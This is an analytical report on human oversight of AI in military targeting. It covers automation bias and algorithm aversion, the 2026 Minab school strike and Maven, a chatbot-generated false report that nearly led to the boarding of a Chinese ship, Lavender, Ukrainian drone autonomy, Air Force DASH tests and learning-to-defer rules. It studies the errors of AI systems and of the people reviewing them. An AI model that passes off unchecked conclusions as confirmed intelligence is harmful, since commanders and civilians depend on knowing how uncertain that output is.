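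More accurate software can make a human-machine team safer even if the operator misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a drone's software makes 1,000 requests to attack, of which 100 are wrong, and the operator misses 20 of those. An update reduces the wrong requests to 10, but the operator, who now sees so few, misses six. Only six mistakes get through instead of 20, but the operator now catches four rather than 80, so nearly all the safety comes from the software.

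The danger comes when conditions change. If snow or a new kind of camouflage raises the number of wrong requests to 100 again, an operator who still misses 60% of them will let 60 through. That is three times as many as before the update, even though the software is no worse than the old version. A few obvious mistakes might make the operator more watchful, but mistakes that are hard to recognise will not.

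### Losing the picture and the skill

Someone flying an aircraft has to keep track of its speed, height and surroundings, but someone watching an autopilot can let that knowledge go out of date without noticing, and must rebuild it before taking over. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between spotting a system's errors and taking over when it fails, and note that taking over safely requires enough awareness of the situation. In the MIT drone experiment, problems that operators had not noticed accounted for most of the time that drones spent waiting for help.

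Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when people have to take over suddenly. Over the Atlantic in 2009, ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew's actions then caused a stall, and the aircraft crashed. They received a stall warning, but there were so many alerts that they struggled to work out what was happening. A drone operator could face the same problem if the software returned control just as several sensors failed.

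Operators take longer to lose their skills. Automation had made stalls uncommon, so pilots had fewer chances to practise handling difficult situations. After the crash, some analysts worried that pilots had become too dependent on automation. One crash is not enough evidence to establish how quickly skills fade or whether practice would have saved this aircraft. The National Academies call for more research into how the design of human-AI teams affects the skills people retain.

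People can also learn a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help. In the third experiment, their error rate did not fall when they began working alone. The bias also spread to ambiguous cases, which suggests that they had learned a wrong rule for classifying what they saw.

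For an army, this finding weakens the assumption that a person can serve as an independent backup. An analyst who has spent a year with software that mistakes logging trucks for launchers may start to make the same mistake, and may keep making it after the army withdraws the software. The experiments did not involve soldiers or targets, so it is unknown how long such an effect would last in a targeting cell.

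### Time pressure

Checking takes time, so hurried people often give it up first. They can read a recommendation in a second but may need ten to examine the video it is based on. In the MIT experiment, participants attacked cancelled targets more often when they were busier.

Participants in the aircraft experiment also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about three percentage points. But Horowitz and Kahn made those rounds harder by hiding more of the aircraft and limiting the time, and always placed them after the easier ones. Their result therefore cannot separate the effects of haste, poor evidence and tiredness.

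More time helps only if operators use it. The Patriot crew had about a minute, which is long enough to wait for a change in a flight path or perhaps to ask a neighbouring battery what it could see. But they had learned in training to treat speed as part of doing the job well. A crew will use a minute to check a target only if their commanders accept that checking will sometimes let a real missile get closer.

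### Do explanations help?

Designers often try to prevent blind trust by making a system explain its conclusions. For example, software that marks a truck as a launcher might also highlight the shape of its cargo bed. Ryseff (2024) argues in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* that this usually fails. He writes that experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate.

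Ryseff gives two reasons. First, people tend to assume that others are telling the truth unless they notice signs of deception, and an AI shows none of the usual human signs. Second, an AI's explanation describes how it reached its answer, but not how to find the right one. Operators who can already recognise a launcher do not need the explanation, and the rest learn from it only that the AI seems to have worked carefully.

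The second reason does not account for operators who can check a clue they might not have found themselves. An analyst may not notice that a truck's cargo bed looks like a launching rail until the software highlights it. The analyst may then look and see that the apparent rail is a stack of logs. In that case, the explanation would help the analyst reject the recommendation.

The National Academies take the opposite view from Ryseff. They call transparency and explainability a key means of giving people the awareness and trust they need, and add that a system should do this without overloading people. Their conclusion identifies research needs and does not itself show that explanations reduce errors. Ryseff's article does not describe the experiments behind his claim, so it is hard to judge how closely they resemble military work.

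A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti supports a position between the two. According to the West Point researchers' summary of it, designs reduce automation bias most when they make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

In the Tornado case, a display reading "missile, 95% confidence" would have given the Patriot crew another reason to fire. If it had read "missile: descending towards you, no friendly reply", it would have shown how much the classification depended on the missing reply. A crew who knew that their battery lacked the unencrypted codes might then have doubted the classification, though nobody can know whether they would have made the connection within a minute. Testers can find out whether such a display helps by comparing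 how many wrong targets crews approve, and how many right ones they refuse, with and without it.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Operators can also reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. For example, an analyst who ignores a correct "civilian" label may cause deaths that the label could have prevented.

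Overconfidence is one reason experts may dismiss a good system. In the aircraft experiment, people who had done better in practice were less likely to change their answers, which makes sense if they really are better than the adviser. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier work which found that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. One publicised mistake could therefore lead crews to ignore a system that is still better than they are.

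The West Point study appears to show that aversion to AI advice is common. In it, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The study concludes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

Those figures probably overstate the problem. The study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. It also seems to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with them, because its 516 trials for the cadets roughly match the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The cadets had averaged 77% in practice, so such cases could account for most of the supposed rejections. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this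 problem, because they count only people who switched to a wrong answer.

People may be especially reluctant to take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who had the robot as an adviser reported following it blindly. But these are self-reports, and people may not notice how much the advice has influenced them. A commander might reject software's advice on whether a strike is justified but accept its count of the civilians nearby, even though the decision depends on that count.

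Rejecting a machine's warning can also be the right decision. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly decided that a computer warning of an American missile launch was false and did not report it to his superiors. But an equally sceptical officer could dismiss a real warning. To better distinguish real warnings from false ones, operators need evidence from outside the machine and a record of how often it has been wrong in similar conditions.

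## How has human oversight worked in recent wars?

Most of what is known about oversight in recent wars comes from officials and soldiers who spoke anonymously, so few details are certain. In some of their accounts, the data was wrong before anyone reviewed it. In others, a reviewer missed a mistake they could have caught, or commanders had set a pace or cut staff in ways that made a proper review unlikely.

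### How much time was there to check each target in Iran?

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work would have about 29 minutes per target, and 100 would have nearly two and a half hours. The real number of reviewers is not public.

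Reviewers probably had more than a day to check the targets, because staff had prepared many of them long before. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders say that people would normally review such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But several people have to examine each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer each did so in turn, 20 reviewers would have less than ten minutes per check.

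The final approval is harder to divide among more people. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a former senior defence official who said this approval usually comes from a three-star commander. Few officers hold that rank. If they approve long lists rather than single targets, their approval is only as reliable as the checks their staff have already made.

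The first day was also unusually busy. US forces struck 13,000 targets over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the first day's pace.

Officials told Bloomberg that staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that the Maven software cut much of this work to several minutes. Commanders could have used the time saved to check the targets, but the officials said the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to settle the list.

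### The school in Minab

On the first morning, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 dead, and Iranian authorities have said at least 175.

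The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by late September. President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles, although Iran has no Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

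The data failure is the best-documented part of the case. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by about 2016 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. American target records still listed the site as a military facility.

One intelligence analyst had noticed changes by 2019 and written a note about them. The note never reached the people choosing targets because the analyst's software wasn't connected to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. It is unclear who should have corrected the entry, but a person familiar with the process told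 the Post that the job probably belonged to either Centcom's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Reviewers then had several chances to catch the error. Albergotti explains that someone who saw only a current satellite photo and an out-of-date description had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing the photo with an older one would have revealed the new walls. An internet search would also have helped, since the school had its own website, and twenty-nine minutes would have been enough time for one. Rereading the out-of-date description, even for two hours, would not have exposed the error.

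American procedure also includes an optional check called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether Centcom carried it out. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have had updated vetting.

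Commanders and the Pentagon's leadership were responsible for some of the failures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that this was due to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether a reviewer would have raised concerns.

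CNN reported a more serious allegation in July. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, people in the targeting process knew about the general weakness in the data beforehand, and better software would not have made anyone act on their warnings.

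Human Rights Watch (2026) argued within two weeks that the military had clearly not taken all the feasible precautions the law of war requires. The UN investigators later reached a similar conclusion and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### Was Maven to blame?

Maven was part of the process that selected the school, but no published evidence shows that it chose the school by itself. Officials told Bloomberg that the site, still wrongly classified, went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defence official warned against assuming that AI caused the error, because the United States had been building target lists for Iran for decades and the site was probably already on one.

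Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used with Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists. But by September, officials involved in the investigation were saying that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

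These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, the software passed it on, and some of those who received it may have assumed that the software had checked it. That would be an error of omission and partly a failure of training, because Centcom could have told its staff what Maven did not check.

Maven's ability to recognise objects was probably less important, because the Minab site was a fixed building that already had a label. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, which would matter a great deal if it were searching drone video for trucks.

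Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World, summarising another Bloomberg report, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

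Checks like these could well have flagged the school. But Maven still cannot correct the main database, so a wrong entry stays there until a person changes it. The checks may also encourage the habit the officials described. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are out of date and Maven flags 15 of them. If analysts then examine only the flagged targets, they will miss the other five, including any they would once have found.

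There is little public evidence on whether Maven has made strikes safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American experiments with military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm increased when the technology arrived. This does not prove that the software caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

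The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, though they had made no final decision. Both chambers of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. Until outsiders can read the report, they cannot tell which of the known failures mattered most.

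### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, people stopped an operation based on an AI system's mistake. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An intelligence report had stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

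Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account of how a chatbot's error nearly led US forces to board a ship. An analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called the operation off.

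CNN's sources did not explain what prompted that closer look. It could have been a routine final check, which would probably work again, or one officer's suspicion, which the military can't count on next time. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The account rests on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Centcom did not immediately comment.

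Keating's diagnosis of automation bias fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the cargo documents. It fits less well with the officials who received the report, because they did not know that AI had helped to write it and trusted it as a familiar kind of document. A line at the top stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and that nobody had confirmed it, might have prompted the closer look before any aircraft took off.

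Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from. Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking the information those systems produce.

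The officials who stopped the boarding prevented a dangerous confrontation, much as Petrov may have done in 1983. They had time because an intercepting force takes a while to reach a ship and can turn back on the way. The case shows that a late human check can work when commanders can still reverse the action. How often such checks work is unknown, because nobody has counted the false reports that officials failed to catch.

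### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, was supposed to identify members of Hamas. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers in the early days of the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it made errors as much as 10% of the time.

The magazine's investigation, published in April 2024, relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that they typically spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

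Both accounts say a person approved each attack, but they disagree about what that person did. If the officers described the check correctly, it could catch a mistake only when the target was a woman. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, and 100 of them do not belong to Hamas. If 90 of those 100 are men, checking the target's sex removes ten people and leaves 90, even if the officer spends an hour on it. To catch the rest, the officers would have needed to check something else, such as whether anything besides Lavender's output connected the person to Hamas.

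The 10% figure also leaves out much of the harm. It concerns whether the system identified the right person, so it does not count relatives or neighbours killed in an attack on someone it identified correctly.

If commanders knew the error rate and still allowed such brief checks, the main failure was theirs. An officer with 20 seconds and a long list can do little about a policy that accepts one wrong name in ten. The Israeli military denies the allegation, and outsiders would need the records of individual approvals to test it.

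### Operators and drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the people who oversee drones are targets. The Cipher Brief describes a Russian drone unit, Rubicon, that attacks Ukrainian forces well behind the front. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Frontline units are often at only 50% to 60% of full strength, so experienced operators are difficult to replace.

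Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said the country needs to get drone operators off the battlefield. His first goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in Ukraine, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy. An operator in a distant, safe room can still judge every target, and may do it better than someone under fire, but with full autonomy nobody judges the target during the attack. The danger to operators is a good reason to move them away from the front, but does not by itself justify removing them from the decision.

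Jamming is the stronger argument for autonomy, because a distant operator can do nothing without a working link. Much of the autonomy now in use in Ukraine is partial. The Cipher Brief reports that drones mostly use it to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and steer themselves over the last part of an attack, and that full autonomy remains rare. When a drone steers itself over that last part, a person has usually chosen the target but may be unable to call off the drone if the link drops. The risk grows with the length of that part, as it does with the age of an approval that goes out of date.

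Drones that choose targets without any communications link, like those running Occam's software, may leave no video behind if they destroy themselves in the attack. Investigators would then struggle to establish what a drone hit, let alone why, and the commander would have no record to help improve the limits for the next mission.

Current software also misses many targets. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has little commercial reason to understate what his products can do. A Ukrainian unit that removed all its operators might therefore miss many targets that a person would have found.

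Review time is in question for Ukraine's Avengers software, as it was for the strikes on Iran. At 12,000 identifications a week, one analyst working day and night would have 50 seconds for each, and thirty analysts would have 25 minutes. The Cipher Brief asks when checking at this volume becomes a formality. To judge that, the army would need to know, as well as the volume, how many analysts do the work, what share of the identifications they reject, and how many of those rejections are correct.

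The case for less human involvement is much stronger when the target is another drone. The same article argues that more civilians and soldiers could die if a person had to approve every interception during a mass attack than if Octopus interceptors acted under rules set beforehand. That is plausible, because the incoming drones arrive quickly and have no people on board. The argument does not apply to a drone attacking trucks on a road, where a mistake may kill the driver and a short delay often matters little.

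### Mistakes without AI

People also attack the wrong target when no AI is involved. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from August 2009, when Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

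Ramos's three sources all agreed, but they may not have been independent. Soldiers who had just heard that the enemy was close would have been more likely to see an enemy in any moving figure. Tired people can produce this kind of false agreement without a computer. The Patriot crew in 2003 had a similar problem with the missing identification reply.

The accident makes it unfair to compare software with a perfect human reviewer. So does the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, in which American forces misidentified the target and killed ten civilians. But single accidents cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes. To find out, an army would have to compare both in similar situations, counting their correct decisions not to attack as well as their errors.

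Ramos thinks people must decide in close combat on the ground, because they have to work out what someone intends. A child crouching by a road, for example, could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to cause mistakes. He does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision in 2009, but he acknowledges that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The software would have needed information that contradicted the other reports, such as the exact position of every Ranger on the ridge.

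## What is optimal oversight, and how could a military learn it?

Some researchers would divide tasks between people and machines by comparing the two. On this view, optimal oversight is the arrangement of people and machines that is expected to do the least harm in a particular task, counting missed targets and delays as well as wrongful strikes. It could mean two reviewers for one task and none for another.

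A human check improves results in some tasks and worsens them in others. An army can measure which tasks benefit, so it should assign roles according to those measurements and revise the roles when conditions change. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at the US Army Research Laboratory, make a similar case for headquarters planning in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*. They think that no single way of combining people and machines suits every task, and that roles "must stem from systematic testing and evaluation" of the whole team's performance.

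The third step follows from the first two only if only results matter when an army chooses who decides, and some people reject that premise.

### When is a review worth having?

Suppose software recommends strikes, and an army is considering whether a person should review each one before it goes ahead. The review does good when the reviewer stops a wrongful strike. It does harm when the reviewer refuses a right one, and it takes time in every case. On average, it is worth having if:

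p × d × W > (1 − p) × f × M + t

- p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong.
- d is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches.
- f is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects.
- W is the cost of a wrongful strike.
- M is the cost of a missed strike, meaning a right target that the army does not attack.
- t is the average cost of the delay.

The left side is the harm that a review prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes.

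Only the relative sizes of the harms matter, so M can be 1. Suppose a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed one (W = 10), and the delay from each review is a tenth as bad as a missed strike (t = 0.1). The software is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewer catches half of its errors and rejects 5% of its right recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong and the reviewer stops 50 of them, which prevents 500 units of harm. The reviewer also rejects 45 of the 900 right ones, which causes 45 units of harm, and the delays cause another 100. For each recommendation, the review prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 0.145, so it is worth having.

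Now suppose the reviewer approves almost everything, for reasons like those behind the accidents described earlier, and catches 5% of the errors while rejecting 1% of the right recommendations. The review then prevents 0.05 units and causes 0.109, so the army would do better without it.

A higher W can reverse that result. If a wrongful strike is 30 times as bad as a missed one, the same inattentive reviewer prevents 0.15 units of harm and still causes 0.109. The two amounts are equal when W is about 22.

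It seems odd to keep such a poor reviewer because mistakes have become more serious. This result arises because the condition compares only review with no review. The army could also refuse to attack on this software's advice. If it had no other way to find the targets, it would then miss every correct target, an average loss of 0.9 units per recommendation.

| Average harm per recommendation | W = 10 | W = 30 |
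|---|---|---|
| Attack on every recommendation | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Attack after a careful review | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Attack after an inattentive review | 1.06 | 2.96 |
| Never attack | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When W is 10, the software is worth using only with the careful reviewer. When W is 30, the army should not use it with either reviewer, and a reviewer would have to catch about three-quarters of its errors to make it worth using. An army that asked only whether to add a reviewer would overlook the option of not using the software at all.

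In air defence, a missed target may be the greater danger. If letting a missile through is 50 times as bad as missing a truck, even the careful reviewer causes 2.35 units of harm and prevents 0.50. Delay can also do far more than 0.1 units of harm when the missile may arrive before the reviewer has finished. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports experts' warnings about fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may not operate under the same oversight. Such an enemy is a good reason to give delay more weight, but it doesn't affect how often an army's own software is wrong.

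### Do teams beat people or machines alone?

The best evidence that human checks help in some tasks and harm in others comes from civilian experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

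The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks and found both patterns:

| Share of correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
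| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a skilled analyst may improve on the results of weak software but could make the results of excellent software less accurate.

Lower accuracy does not always mean more harm, because a test that counts correct answers gives a wrongful strike and a missed one equal weight. The cautious reviewer at the start of this report stopped 40 wrongful strikes but blocked 95 right ones. Leaving delay aside, the break-even condition favours keeping that reviewer if a wrongful strike is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed one. The survey's average is therefore a poor reason to remove reviewers from strikes that could kill civilians.

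More capable AI has not closed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone, teams fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain errors that a conventional review would have caught.

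Both surveys give some support to dividing the work. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 survey, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams beat both people alone and AI alone by 0.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2026 survey found better results where people and AI divided the work (p = 0.031), though other features of those experiments might explain the difference. For a strike, software might search hours of video for vehicles while an analyst checks what nearby buildings are used for. The analyst would then add information instead of giving a second opinion on the same picture.

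Some human-machine teams outperform both the person and the machine working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an experiment on ordering stock, people who worked with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. All of them also had advice from a standard ordering algorithm. Ordering stock is very different from choosing targets, but the result shows that a team doesn't have to do worse than its better member.

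A theoretical paper, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), relates a team's gains to how far its members' errors overlap and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If software misjudges 10% of pictures and the analyst reviewing its work misjudges the same 10%, the analyst is right 90% of the time but catches none of the software's errors. An army therefore cannot work out d from an analyst's score on an ordinary recognition test.

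Ryseff applies the same idea to choosing software, arguing that the Pentagon should judge a model by what it adds to the team. Suppose soldiers find 70 of 100 roadside bombs on their own. One detector finds 60, but the soldiers would have found 55 of those anyway, so together they find 75. Another detector finds only 20, but the soldiers would have missed all of them, so together they find 90. A test of the detectors alone would favour the first, even though the second helps the soldiers find more bombs.

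### What did the Air Force's DASH experiments measure?

The US Air Force tested teams of this kind in Las Vegas in 2025, in three two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants included air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control station. Developers watched them work and built software to help them.

After the first experiment, in April, a senior officer said machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). Elizabeth Frost, a psychologist at the laboratory, later said average decision time had fallen sevenfold.

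In the second experiment, held in the summer, crews chose a weapon for each identified target, with or without the software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as crews working alone, and was about as accurate as they were. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the department claims that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

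Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the experiment, was more cautious. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked; for example, it might choose an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

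That check could use up much of the time saved. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of the 300 would be wrong. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to check them all, three times as long as the crews took to make their own plans. The software would have to put the best options first, and the person would then depend on its ranking.

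The third experiment, in September, covered more complicated plans. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account by Henley, reports that the best software produced valid plans 97% of the time, in under a minute. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were valid. These figures compare the best program with typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects themselves. Claude had given weather as an example of something the earlier software got wrong.

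A 97% success rate puts p in the break-even condition at 0.03. It does not give d or f, which depend on whether the crews would have caught the other 3% and whether they would have rejected good plans. The Air Force's announcements compare people with machines, or crews with and without software, but not assisted crews with the software alone. In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Frost said that teams "will be able to outperform" any person or machine working independently, but the published figures do not test that prediction.

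They also do not settle the opposite claim. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, compared machines with human operators in July and said, "Let the AI do it." For the planning task in the third experiment, he would be right if the 97% held in real conditions and reviewers only added delay. The Air Force could check this by running the software alone in the same scenarios.

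A larger experiment in May 2026 linked three programs from different developers. One identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third drew up plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager as saying the team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one, though the analysis was still under way. When programs are linked, an error in one can carry through to the next. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, all three are right only about 73% of the time. Someone who sees only the final plan may not notice that the first program misidentified the target. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* adds that researchers have been collecting data on workload. Those data would help explain why people missed errors, but researchers would still need to count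 the errors.

### Which cases should go to a person?

The break-even condition uses averages, so it treats every recommendation alike. An army could instead review the cases where a person is most likely to help. A deferral rule selects these cases, and software can learn such a rule from past decisions.

In an older method, rejection learning, the software passes a case to a person when it is not confident enough. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores how good the person is. In their example, software that looks for skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so passing those cases to the doctor would add errors. Their method, learning to defer, replaces the fixed penalty for passing on a case with the errors the person is expected to make on it. Rejection learning gives the same result only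 if the person is equally reliable in every case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train such a system. For trucks in drone video, it would work like this:

1. Engineers collect past cases. Each has the video, the correct answer and an analyst's answer.
2. They train two functions together. A classifier identifies the truck, and a "rejector" chooses whether the classifier or the analyst should decide.
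3. For a new truck, the system passes the case to the analyst if the analyst is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.
4. Engineers can add a cost for asking the analyst, so that the system does so only when the expected improvement is large enough.

If the classifier is 70% likely to be right about a truck in snow, and analysts are right about 85% of similar trucks, the analyst should decide. At night, the classifier might be 60% likely to be right and analysts 55%, so the classifier should decide, even though it is less certain than it was in the snow. If asking the analyst is a tenth as bad as an error, the analyst must be at least ten percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier for asking to be worthwhile.

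Training the two functions together lets the classifier specialise. If analysts will handle the snow, a small classifier can give up some accuracy there to do better elsewhere.

The evidence comes from civilian tasks. Madras and colleagues simulated several kinds of decision-makers, including biased and inconsistent ones, and report that deferral made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on photographs, offensive messages and chest X-rays, often with simulated experts. Later work, reviewed in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), extends the method to several experts, so a system could choose between an image analyst and someone who knows the area.

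For weapons, a rule based only on whether the human or the machine is more likely to be right would be dangerous. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, attacking a truck that is 90% likely to be a launcher does more expected harm than sparing it. Attacking does less expected harm only when the probability exceeds about 91%. Mozannar and Sontag's general formula allows for different costs, but someone still has to supply them.

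A deferral rule also determines which attacks go ahead with no review. An army could use it more cautiously by having a person review every attack and using the rule to select which ones also need a second analyst or more time. This would save less labour, but a fault in the rule would not remove the only human check.

### Four ways to measure oversight

An army needs figures for each task, in the conditions where it expects to fight. Each method of collecting them leaves something out.

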